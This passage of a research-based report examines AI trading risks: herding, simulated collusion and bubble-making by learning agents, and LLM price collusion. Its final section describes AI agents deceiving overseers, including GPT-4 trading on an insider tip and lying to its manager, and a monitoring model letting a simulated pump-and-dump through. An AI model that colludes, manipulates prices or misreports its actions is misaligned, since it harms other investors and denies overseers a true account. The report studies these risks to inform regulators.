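The estimates are fairly weak. Meng and Chen inferred β from how long prices stay away from the values implied by analysts' forecasts, and they acknowledge that slow learning by investors would produce the same pattern. To see whether investors are becoming more alike, they compared the quarterly holdings of large American investment managers. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose from 0.089 in the years up to 2016 to 0.100 in the years up to 2022. The rise is small and may partly reflect how much money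 investors put into a few giant technology companies. Meng and Chen ran further tests to account for this, but quarterly holdings cannot show which managers sold in the same minute.

Meng and Chen also simulated a market of 500 institutions over about 20 years. The worst fall was 13.8% when 10% of the institutions used AI with a signal correlation of 0.3, and 39.8% when 90% used AI with a correlation of 0.7. Volatility on ordinary days was similar in both markets, so calm trading would not have warned anyone of the larger fall. The institutions took about eight years to converge on AI and more than fifteen to move away from it, because their staff's judgement had decayed. This is the same loss of skill described earlier for water plants and hospitals, and it would leave the market with fewer people able to disagree with the models' output.

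### Shared models and shared selling rules

Many people now ask chatbots for investment advice, and some firms are building agents that also act on it. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which such agents manage ordinary clients' savings. The share prices follow the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. Each agent assesses every share, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk and trades.

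Two selling rules matter most. Half the agents cut their holdings when market volatility exceeds the client's target, and 30% sell half their holdings once the client has lost more than 15%. Clients also talk to their agents more after a large price move, which triggers more trading.

Kohli measured how much the agents' own trading pushes down the whole market over five days. In the worst 1% of cases, the fall was at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. A fifteenfold increase in the agents' share therefore made severe falls only about three and a half times as large, whereas Meng and Chen expect risk to grow faster than adoption.

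Part of the disagreement comes from price impact. Kohli assumes that impact grows with the square root of order size, as studies of large orders have found, so an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. When Kohli instead made impact proportional to order size and had every agent use the selling rules, the measured feedback still reached only 0.06, compared with Meng and Chen's range of 0.15 to 0.35. Illiquidity, in the form of a larger price impact, strengthens the feedback in Kohli's model but weakens it in Meng and Chen's, and the events of 2010 fit Kohli's better. But Kohli's agents hold at most a fifth of the market, while Meng and Chen's investors may make up most of it. Whether risk grows faster than adoption depends on how strong the feedback is in real markets, which nobody has measured well.

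#### The monoculture floor

However many clients the agents serve, their opinions amount to those of very few independent investors. Kohli calls this limit the monoculture floor. The effective number of independent investors is

1 / {(1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]}.

The term h is the part of an agent's view that comes from the client's own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. The overlap between different companies' models, c, is 0.48. H is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares and measures how concentrated they are. One company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, which gives an H of 0.66. The bracket is then 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66, or 0.82, and 1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.82) is about 2, so ten million clients would have roughly two independent opinions among them.

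Splitting the market among countless small suppliers would raise the number only to 3.5, because models from different companies still agree so often.

In Kohli's simulations, severe market-wide falls were about the same size whether all agents used one supplier or held unrelated views. Agents usually pay for one share by selling another, so those that agree tend to buy and sell the same companies' shares together while the market as a whole barely moves. When Kohli made agents trade more aggressively on their views, the largest swings in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, but market-wide falls didn't grow.

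The whole market falls only when agents cut their shareholdings at the same time, and their selling rules make them do so. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused severe falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by older automated advisers, which used the same views but reviewed each client monthly on staggered dates.

The result depends on the models disagreeing mainly about which shares to prefer, and it does not cover a shared error about the whole market. When Kohli fed five days of false bad news to the dominant supplier's agents, prices fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the same error affected one of ten equal suppliers. A regulator worried about a faulty or hacked model therefore still has good reason to want several suppliers.

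#### What reduced the selling

Kohli tested remedies with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in severe market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers in place of one dominant one | about 0% |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping agents' trading when it passes 20% of daily volume | −35% |
| Giving agents different settings for their selling rules | −52% |
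| Slower trading, the cap and different settings together | −63% |

Adding random noise to each agent's view, so that fewer of them agreed, made severe falls 12% larger at the strongest setting. It also left clients worse off by the equivalent of 2.3% a year, because the agents traded constantly on the noise. A very tight cap on trading cut severe falls by 59% but took effect on more than half of all days, which would interfere with ordinary business. With slower trading and varied settings already in place, the looser cap took effect on fewer than 1% of days.

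Varying the settings works best for selling rules based on volatility, because all the agents measure the same market volatility and trading more slowly doesn't change what they measure. Slower trading works best for rules based on a client's losses. Those rules already trigger at different times for different clients, but each one sets off a large sale that a thin market can't easily absorb.

The combined remedy reduced severe falls by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions, at no measurable cost to clients. Nagaraj and Lee, whose work on shared models appears in the previous section, want regulators to act before a failure. Kohli agrees, but wants regulators to vary the selling rules before addressing the number of suppliers.

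In a replay of the early 2020 crash, with agents managing 10% of the market, these 20 shares fell 8.6 percentage points further than the actual 39.7%. In a replay of the 2008 crisis, the agents made the low slightly shallower, because they sold early and began buying again before the bottom. The problem is fast crashes, since the agents hardly changed everyday volatility, as in Meng and Chen's simulations. It was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

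A regulator would learn more about the risk of a severe fall from the AI agents' combined buying and selling than from supplier concentration. In Kohli's study of 240 simulated markets, a forecast based on that total, public prices and an estimate of price impact explained 56% of the variation in severe falls in the markets held back for testing. Supplier concentration explained none of it. Rival platforms would have to pool their figures to produce the total, but Kohli describes a way to do this without revealing any client's trades.

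The simulation leaves out investors who would buy once prices had fallen too far. These investors could soften a crash, or make it worse by selling ahead of the agents. The agents also follow fixed rules that mimic language models' opinions, so the results are weak evidence of how real language models would react to one another's selling.

### Investors that learn and investors that reason

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested how AI systems behaved when they played investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund.

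The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can leave early. An investor who leaves early receives 1. The fund's strength is a number between 0.4 and 1, and an investor who stays receives twice that number if nobody leaves early. But the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out early, and the investors who stay bear the loss. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if everyone else stays but only 0.79 if the other 29 leave. As in a bank run, an investor who expects many others to leave does better to leave too.

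Every investor should leave if the strength is below 0.5, whatever the others do, and stay if it is above about 0.76. Between those values, either outcome is possible in theory, depending on what investors expect each other to do.

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each learner kept a score for leaving and a score for staying at each level of fund strength. After every round, it moved the score for its choice a tenth of the way toward the payoff it had just received, and it experimented less and less over 500,000 rounds. The second used DeepSeek's R1, a large language model, which reasoned from a description of the game to an answer. Each language-model investor was a separate run of the model and had no access to the others.

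When the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, both the Q-learners and the language models did what theory predicts. In the middle range, the Q-learners all switched from leaving to staying at the same level of strength. The language models received identical instructions but formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed. Each decision made sense given the model's belief, but the total number of withdrawals would have been hard to forecast.

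The researchers then added a risk of default. Staying in the fund now paid 2 with a probability equal to the fund's strength, and nothing otherwise, instead of a certain amount. The average payoff was the same, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. The language models did, but the Q-learners left far too often, even when the fund was strong.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Suppose the fund's strength is 0.8 and nobody leaves, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. A learner that scores staying at 1.6 then sees five defaults in a row, each of which cuts its score by 10%. The score ends at 0.94, below the safe payoff of 1, so the learner starts leaving. It now seldom tries staying, so the low score goes uncorrected. A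 default hurts everyone who stayed, so many learners can lower their scores together, and once they leave, the actual payoff from staying falls too.

Finally, the researchers hid the fund's strength and gave each investor a slightly different estimate of it. The Q-learners again left too often, though this time only some of them left. The language models became more consistent. In theory, investors with private estimates should all leave below one cut-off, about 0.57 for these numbers, and the language models clustered around that value.

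That agrees well with theory, but panics still happen in the theory. Investors who follow the cut-off abandon a fund with a strength of 0.56, even though it would pay a 12% profit if everyone stayed. A regulator could at least plan for these runs, which would be easier to predict than those of language models that all know the fund's true strength.

The experiments show why it is misleading to treat all AI traders as alike. If a fund replaced its Q-learners with language models, it would still count as an AI user, so φ in Meng and Chen's formula would not change. Yet the fund might stop fleeing from rare losses and start acting on guesses about its rivals. Slightly different estimates also brought the language models' beliefs closer together but made the Q-learners' decisions worse, so a rule requiring firms to use more varied data could have opposite effects on the two.

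Real trading systems are much more complex than a table of scores, and professional investors would not normally let a program learn through half a million trials with their money. Anand and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that the choice of design matters than of how any particular fund would behave.

### How worried the Bank of England is

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that "deep trading agents" might collude or worsen volatility (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, though he named herding as a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned again that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility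 and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

These statements are consistent, because Hall's 2025 remark was about what the Bank could see at the time and his warnings are about what agents might do once firms give them more freedom. But the Bank's concern seems to have grown. In April 2026 it rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was testing for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's November assessment of financial stability considered how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information.

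In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their aims had drifted from the ones they were given. She also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, to find out which design features make agents herd. This is worth testing because Q-learners and language models behaved so differently in the fund experiments.

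The traders quoted earlier, who think agents are a long way from replacing them, agree with Breeden about the present. Few British firms let agents execute trades, and a person who must approve an order can refuse to sell into a panic. But approval helps only if the person rejects the AI's recommendation, and when prices are falling fast, a fund manager whose AI recommends selling may have little time to question it and strong reasons to follow it.

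This kind of selling does not require autonomous agents. In Kohli's simulations, fixed rules about volatility and losses caused most of the damage, and investors had adopted such rules long before language models existed. Kohli cites an estimate that strategies with up to $2 trillion in assets adjust their holdings to volatility in some way. If banks and advice platforms apply similar rules to millions of personal accounts, they could deepen the next fast crash even if a human trader approves every large order.

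## How AI traders learn to collude and manipulate prices

AI traders can learn to act alike because it pays, at the expense of the people they trade with. Investors in a herd, by contrast, usually hurt themselves, because selling together gets all of them a worse price. In tacit collusion, rivals earn more than competition would allow, without agreeing or communicating. Most of the evidence that AI traders can collude this way comes from simulated markets in which fairly simple programs learn by trial and error.

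### Learning from scores

The Q-learners in the fund experiment kept a score for each choice and moved it toward each new payoff. In a market that continues from one period to the next, an action can also change the situation the trader faces afterwards. The full Q-learning rule allows for this:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + ρ × best Q(s′)].

Q(s, a) is the learner's score for action a in situation s. π is the profit just earned, s′ is the next situation, and best Q(s′) is the learner's highest score for any action in s′. α sets how far one new result moves the score, and ρ sets how much future profit counts compared with present profit.

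Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95 and an order has a score of 10. If the order earns 1 and leads to a situation whose best score is also 10, its new score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 + 9.5), or 10.05. A larger order with the same starting score earns 1.2 but leads to a situation whose best score is only 8. Its new score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1.2 + 7.6), or 9.88. The learner now ranks the larger order lower, although it earned more at the time, and the table of scores does not record why the next situation was worse.

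The learner usually takes the action with the highest score and, as in the fund experiment, tries others less and less often.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues used learning programs to set prices for two simulated firms selling similar products. Each program set its firm's price knowing only what both firms had charged in the previous period. The researchers did not tell the programs to cooperate, but in most settings the firms still captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit a joint monopoly would have made.

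Calvano and colleagues then forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. The other firm cut its price in response, and both returned to the old, high prices over the next several periods. The first firm lost more from this price war than it had gained from the cut. Economists call this response enforcement because it makes cheating on a cartel unprofitable.

It is harder for a trader on an exchange than for a shop to notice that a rival has started to compete. A shop can see its rival's prices, but a trader sees the market price and usually not who placed which order.

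### Hiding among random orders

In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle published what became a standard model of trading on private information. In the model, an informed trader "camouflages orders among noise traders" while a market maker sets the price from the total flow of orders (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash.

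Suppose two informed traders know what a share will turn out to be worth. Everyone else knows only the average, and the true value typically differs from it by about $1. Noise traders place random orders that typically add up to about 1 unit (say, 1,000 shares) of net buying or selling. The $1 and the 1 unit are standard deviations. The market maker can't tell informed orders from random ones, so it raises the price by λ for each unit of net buying.

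If the share is worth v more than the average, and the two traders order x and x′, the first expects to earn

x × [v − λ(x + x′)].

The best order is x = (v − λx′)/2λ. When both traders follow this rule, each orders v/3λ. The market maker sets λ so that the price is its best estimate of the share's value, which makes λ 0.47. Each trader therefore orders 0.71 units for every $1 of extra value.

A cartel would choose the total order that maximizes the two traders' combined profit, v/2λ. If λ stays at 0.47, each trader orders v/4λ, or 0.53 units per $1 of v, and earns 9/8 as much as under competition. They earn more by ordering less because smaller orders move the price less, so each unit brings a larger profit.

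| | First trader's order per $1 | Second trader's order per $1 | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | 0.71 | 100 | 100 |
| Both hold back | 0.53 | 0.53 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Only the first holds back | 0.53 | 0.80 | 84 | 127 |

The profits in the table are percentages of what each trader earns under competition. A trader whose rival holds back earns the most by ordering 0.80, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Cheating earns about 14 points extra, but only once. If the rival noticed and competed forever afterwards, the cheater would lose 12.5 points in every later period. A trader who values next period's profit at more than about 53% of today's would therefore prefer to keep holding back.

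But the rival may not notice the cheating. When the share is worth $1 more than average, cheating raises the traders' combined order from 1.06 to 1.33 units, while random orders commonly move the total by a whole unit in either direction. A price that suggests cheating could easily result from unrelated trades, such as someone selling shares to buy a house.

Other investors learn less from the price when the two traders place smaller orders. A share worth $1 more than average rises by 67 cents on average under competition but only 50 cents under a cartel. The cartel also makes the market less liquid if the market maker detects the collusion. Because the informed orders are smaller but reflect the same news, λ rises to 0.50, and every order, including a random one, moves the price more. The cartel then cuts its orders to 0.50 per member, and its gain over competition shrinks from 12.5% to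 6%.

### Punishment and bad luck

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders in a Kyle-type market with two Q-learners. The learners traded a new asset each period, such as an option about to expire, and knew its true value. Each also remembered the previous asset's price and value, and chose from 15 order sizes. Each learner therefore had a table of 46,500 scores, one for every combination of this information and an order size.

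The study also added investors who ignore the news, buying when the price is below the average value and selling when it is above. These might be pension funds hedging a risk, or people who trade on price charts. When there are many of these investors, they largely determine how far an order moves the price (λ), so λ barely changes when the speculators hold back. A cartel's gain is then close to the full 12.5%.

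Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, each lasting until neither learner had changed strategy for a million periods. They measured profit on a scale from 0 for full competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. With many price-only investors, average profit was above 0 at every level of noise and highest when noise was very low or very high. Goldstein later simplified this in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* to collusion at both ends "but not in the middle", although average profit was above 0 there too.

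At the two ends, the learners arrived at similar profits for very different reasons.

#### When noise is low

When there were very few random orders, the learners reached about 0.75 on the scale, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. They used a price-trigger strategy, in which each placed small orders as long as the last price was close to what small orders would produce. If the price moved too far from that level, both traded aggressively for a while, which reduced profits for both.

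Three tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers added an unexpected random order. A tiny order had no effect on average, but above a certain size, any order made both learners respond aggressively, and by about the same amount regardless of how large it was. This is how a trigger works, and it means the learners sometimes punish each other for a trade that neither of them made.

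In the second test, the researchers forced one learner to place an oversized order for one period. It earned more than usual, and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. This punishment weakened a period later and then faded.

In the third and most convincing test, Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the learners' memory. Collusion fell to zero because the learners could no longer detect large price moves and react to them.

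The punishment has to come from the scores, because Q-learners do not reason about rivals. Early in training, both learners choose mostly at random, and large orders earn better scores than small ones. Both therefore start trading aggressively, and prices move a lot. Profits are poor, so even the best score in that situation ends up low.

That low level then affects other scores through the term ρ × best Q(s′). A large order placed after a modest price move leads to a large price move, so its score falls, as in the earlier example. Eventually its score drops below that of a small order, which has hardly changed because the learners rarely tried small orders. Both learners then switch to small orders, earn more, and keep placing them. But after a large price move, the large order still has the best score, and this leftover from early training serves as the punishment.

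The result does not perfectly match the theory, because Dou and colleagues found only that small changes of strategy would not be profitable. It is unclear whether such punishments would deter every form of cheating.

#### When noise is high

With many random orders, the last price reveals little about what the rival did, so punishment can't work. When Dou and colleagues forced one learner to place an oversized order, the other did not react. Profits were still well above the competitive level because both learners had stopped placing aggressive orders, a process the researchers call over-pruning.

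This is the hot stove effect from the fund experiment, except that here it makes speculators trade too little. A wave of random buying can push the price above a share's true value and discourage a learner from placing large orders, because random price moves cause bigger losses on them. A lucky profit has no such lasting effect, because the learner repeats the order until the order's score falls to a realistic level.

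*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Yang, 2025), a discussion of the study, gives an example in which the effect may be useful. In simulations, speculators using Q-learning attacked a currency less often and so triggered fewer crises. Whether the effect is harmful depends on which choice is risky.

| | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of random orders | About a thousandth of one speculator's order | About the same as one speculator's order |
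| Why orders stay small | Large price moves trigger aggressive trading | Past losses leave large orders with low scores |
| Response to a rival's oversized order | Both trade aggressively next period | None |
| Effect of valuing future profit more | More collusion | Almost none |
| Effect of adding noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Average profit of each speculator | About 54 | About 54 |
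| Who loses | Price-only investors lose 108 | Price-only investors lose 88 and noise traders lose 20 |

The first row, calculated from the study's formulas, shows how small random orders are in the low-noise market. Price triggers were common only while random orders stayed below a few percent of one speculator's order, which would be unusual on a busy exchange. When price-only investors are scarce, as in the two-trader example, informed traders have to hide their trades among random orders, so punishment fails at any noise level and the learners collude only through over-pruning.

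The last two rows can make the damage from collusion look larger than it is. By the same formulas, each speculator would earn about 49 under full competition and 55 in a perfect cartel. Other investors lose 108, but they would lose about 98 of that to better-informed traders even without collusion. Collusion accounts for the remaining 10. Dou and colleagues also found that liquidity fell and prices revealed less about true values, as the Kyle example predicts. These indirect effects harm even people who never trade with the speculators, such as a lender who uses the market price to judge a borrower.

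Over-pruning should be the easier of the two to remove, because it comes from poor learning. In noisy markets, lowering both learners' α from 0.01 to 0.001 made them less sensitive to single losses, and each one's profit on the scale fell from roughly 0.7 to 0.2. When only one learner had the lower α, it earned about 1.2, more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit, while the other earned about 0.1. Each firm therefore has a reason to lower its α, even though both earn less once both have done so.

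Dou and colleagues argue that firms might avoid this race, because learners that chose their own α in a simulation with two participants settled on crude settings. But real trading firms compete hard for better software and can't see one another's settings. Price-trigger collusion is more likely to last because it doesn't depend on poor learning. It weakens as competitors join, though, and in the simulations it declined steadily from four speculators upwards.

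### Planning a bubble

Ordinary Q-learning reacts to past results. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), the same three economists then studied speculators that also have a planning module, which estimates how an action now will change the situation several steps ahead. They report that these speculators learned, without communicating, to create bubbles together and profit from them.

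The market in this study includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but have limited money. When a share's true value rises, the speculators buy together and push the price past its new value. The trend followers buy too, pushing it further. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back. The scheme also works in reverse, pushing the price too low.

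Suppose a share is worth $100 and two speculators buy 100 shares each. Their buying moves the price from $100 to $102, so they pay $101 on average. Trend followers then push the price up by $8 and arbitrageurs push it down by $1, leaving it at $109. If the speculators sell together before anyone else reacts, they push the price down to $107 and receive $108 on average, a profit of $7 a share.

The speculators' profit per share equals the amount trend followers push the price up minus the amount arbitrageurs pull it back down. Without trend followers, the speculators would buy at $101, sell at $100 and lose money. The scheme therefore depends on strong feedback trading, and Dou found that the speculators settled on these destabilising strategies when trend followers reacted strongly to price changes.

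Two obstacles make such a scheme harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. One is time inconsistency, meaning that a plan worth agreeing to at the start later stops being worth following. At $109, either speculator could sell first and receive $108.50 on average. If that sale made the trend followers reverse and remove the $8 they had added to the price, the second speculator would have to sell as the price collapsed and could lose money. Each therefore has a reason to sell early, and earlier still if it expects the other to do the same.

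The other obstacle is weak punishment. In the first study, when one learner traded too aggressively, both soon traded aggressively for a period, which hurt the learner that started it. A speculator that fails to help start a bubble is harder to punish, because no large bubble forms and the others have no inflated price to crash at its expense.

According to Dou, the planning speculators overcame both problems with "compounded price-trigger rules". Goldstein describes the mechanism as similar to the price triggers in the first study but more complicated. Speculators using reactive Q-learning did not produce this pattern, which suggests that it depends on the ability to plan.

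A human group that did this on purpose would be manipulating the market. These programs had no rules to break and sent no messages, and Goldstein argues that regulators who look for communication or intent could therefore miss the conduct. Its effects are also worse than those of the collusion in the first study, where speculators held back and prices responded too little to news. Here, prices overshoot and then crash. The scheme begins with a real rise in value, so its early stages would look like an ordinary response to good news.

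A bubble scheme would face more opposition in a real market than in the simulation, which limits it by design. Arbitrageurs with more money could make the scheme unprofitable, and trend followers who lost repeatedly might stop following trends. But many investment funds follow trends as a matter of policy, and the selling rules described in the previous section would deepen the fall in prices once it began.

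### Language models and petrol stations

Language models seem to need far less practice than Q-learners. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market much like Calvano's. Each model saw recent prices and profits and could leave notes for its next turn. Prices were well above the competitive level within 300 periods, while Calvano's learners had needed hundreds of thousands.

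The instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but small differences in their wording had a large effect on prices. Prices were higher when the instructions warned against actions that would reduce profitability than when they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. The models' notes suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid price wars. A firm could therefore push an AI system towards collusion with one innocent-looking sentence that its compliance department might approve.

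In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested language models in a setting closer to trading. In a double auction, buyers and sellers post offers at the same time, as on a stock exchange. This format usually works well even with unsophisticated traders. Aldridge cites a 1993 experiment in which programs bidding at random captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, provided they could not trade at a loss.

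Agrawal and colleagues had language models act as the sellers. The models colluded more when they could message each other, and some colluded more readily than others. Pressure from a boss or oversight also changed their behaviour. Collusion through messages is not tacit, and it leaves a record that an investigator could read. The experiment is therefore better evidence that language models will join a cartel when they have the chance than that they will form one without communicating.

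The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how a station set prices, such as more frequent changes and faster responses to rivals.

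Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with nearby competitors. This pattern would be expected under collusion, since a station with no rival has no one to collude with. Software that simply forecast demand better should have helped both kinds of station. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. An early version of the study, from 2020, put that increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after both stations had switched, which would fit the software learning slowly.

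Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. Assad and colleagues addressed this by using the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one local station. They could not inspect the software, so they can't say whether it learned to punish price cuts or came with cautious rules. German stations also have to report price changes to a public database almost immediately, so a rival's price cut is very easy to detect. This makes petrol pricing closer to Calvano's experiment than to an exchange where random orders make each trader's actions hard to identify.

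### From simulations to real exchanges

Goldstein argues that simulations with AI are unusually good evidence of how AI affects real markets. People who know they are in a laboratory may behave differently than they would in a real market, but algorithms "do not know the difference between the two". He therefore considers the results "quite credible".

A Q-learner, which has only its table of scores, behaves the same way in a simulation as in a real market. This is less true of language models, some of which can recognise that they are probably being tested. Even an algorithm that behaves identically in both places may get different results because the markets differ. A program that colludes with one identical rival in a stable market might not do so with twenty unlike rivals during a banking crisis. Dou and colleagues describe their first study only as a qualitative proof of concept.

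Slow learning is a serious problem for Q-learning in particular. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second during normal American trading hours, the fastest would need more than three years and the slowest about 8,500. Yang doubts that a firm would have enough observations, and adds that market conditions would probably change before the learning finished.

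A firm could instead train its system in a simulator, where speed is no obstacle. An experiment with 1,000 simulations took Dou and colleagues at most six hours of computing. But the firm would have to invent the rivals in its simulator, and a punishment that works against a copy of its own program may not deter a competitor's program. The danger is greater if competitors buy similar systems from one supplier. In Dou and colleagues' main experiments, both learners ran identical programs, though price-trigger collusion survived when the learners updated their scores at different speeds.

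In some simulations, AI traders compete instead of colluding. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, trained AI market makers with a more advanced form of reinforcement learning. A market maker trained without rivals kept a gap of 4.96 between its buying and selling prices. Another, trained for its own profit in competition with the first, kept a gap of 4.19, about 16% narrower, which makes trading cheaper for everyone else.

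The paper, subtitled "Competition without Collusion", used a design that left little room for collusion to develop. One of the market makers earned its reward by reducing a rival's, which gave it a strong incentive to compete. The first market maker was already trained and did not adapt while the others learned, so the two sides could not learn from each other to compete less aggressively. The market makers also couldn't see one another's quotes. When Dou and colleagues removed a similar source of information from their learners, price-trigger collusion disappeared.

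By contrast, Yang cites other research on market making, by Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo, in which market makers using Q-learning did not undercut one another. Yang attributes this to the same bias against risky choices that produces over-pruning. Market makers can evidently learn either behaviour, depending on what they observe, how they learn and what their developers reward.

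Yang and Goldstein also draw different lessons for policy. Yang is reassured that the learners behaved much as economic theory predicts, and concludes that policies based on that theory remain largely valid. Goldstein thinks regulators need a new approach, because they have relied on people finding it hard to collude without talking. Both could be right, since the same conditions may favour collusion among people and among programs, even if programs collude more easily. Goldstein (2026) adds, in slides for a European Central Bank forum, that human traders may still have an advantage over algorithms in many cases, which would limit how much of a market such programs could control.

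Reinforcement learning has already reached stock exchanges in a limited form. Dou and colleagues mention that American regulators approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it. The system adjusts how long certain orders must wait before they can trade but doesn't decide what to buy or sell. Outsiders rarely know whether a trading firm uses learning systems to make those decisions. Goldstein says researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't yet repeat the German petrol study on a stock exchange.

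## AI systems that break market rules and hide it

Unlike the learning programs in the previous section, which could not read the rules they were breaking, a trading agent built on a large language model can read its firm's rules. It also writes reports to its supervisors. It could therefore break a rule that it can state correctly and then give its manager a false account of the trade.

### Four explanations for the same trades

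Suppose the AI systems at two funds buy a thinly traded share on the same days, and its price climbs from $10 to $12. Other investors start buying too. Both systems then sell, the price falls back to $10, and those investors lose money. The exchange's records show who traded and when, but at least four explanations would fit those records.

Each system may only have forecast a rise, without accounting for the effect of its own orders or other people's losses. Brunnermeier gives a similar example of a system that competently pursues the wrong aim without hiding anything. Trained on decades of falling interest rates, it learns to hold long-dated bonds and keeps holding them after rates start to rise.

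The two systems may instead have learned by trial and error to buy and sell together, like the speculators in the simulated bubble. Or one of them may have pushed the price up even though its instructions included the firm's ban on manipulation, then reported that it expected good earnings. A profit target from its owner could be enough to cause this, without the long-term goals that Salib and Goldstein attribute to future AI. Finally, a dishonest employee may have told a system to push up the price, perhaps through a series of requests that each looked harmless.

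| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The system does not represent the harm | Nothing about the rule or the harm in its inputs or memory, and the same trades whether or not it expects a check |
| The systems learned to collude | Trading changes when investigators rerun it with a different rival |
| The system knows the rule and hides a breach | The rule and the real reason appear in its inputs, but its report gives another reason |
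| A dishonest person directs the system | Instructions, approvals or altered settings, without which the trades stop |

Reruns let investigators change one thing at a time. If an agent buys the share in 80 of 100 reruns with an employee's message and in 5 of 100 without it, the message very probably caused the purchase. One rerun would prove little, because language models can produce different outputs from identical inputs.

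Firms may not have the records needed to investigate an AI agent that hides a breach. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds of record that a reviewer would need. In the research it surveys, the record kept most often is the agent's stated reasoning, which an agent hiding a breach would falsify. Human approvals, outside records such as broker statements, and reruns on identical inputs are the least common, and no study kept everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Suppliers also update their models, so the version that investigators rerun may not be the one that traded.

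A dishonest person's scheme can be hard to detect when each order is checked separately. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) put ten AI agents on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange and gave them instructions for a scheme in which one agent would launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and sell out. In four of the eight runs, another AI model judged each financial request before it reached the exchange. It blocked some requests but let most of the suspicious ones through with a warning, and it did not screen messages. In the run that Li and colleagues reconstructed in detail, the model blocked the token's creator from selling several times, but it did not block a later request, and the creator's holding changed in the same period. Because people wrote the roles, the experiment doesn't show that a model would invent such a scheme.

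### The insider-trading test

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes the best-known test, from 2023, of a model that breaks a rule it has been given and hides the breach. In the test, GPT-4 managed a portfolio for an invented firm. A manager wrote that the firm was struggling and needed a much better quarter, GPT-4's search for good trades failed, and a contact forecast a downturn. Then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had also been told that management disapproved of insider trading, which means trading on important information that the public does not have.

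GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs. When it did, it nearly always gave its manager a false reason for the trade, such as its reading of market trends. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it stuck to its false account about nine times in ten. Nobody had told it to use the tip or to lie.

GPT-4 made the illegal trade less often when the researchers reduced the pressure from the manager and the market, or when the risk of getting caught was high compared with the profit. Instructions against breaking the law also reduced the illegal trading, but even an explicit ban on insider trading did not eliminate it.

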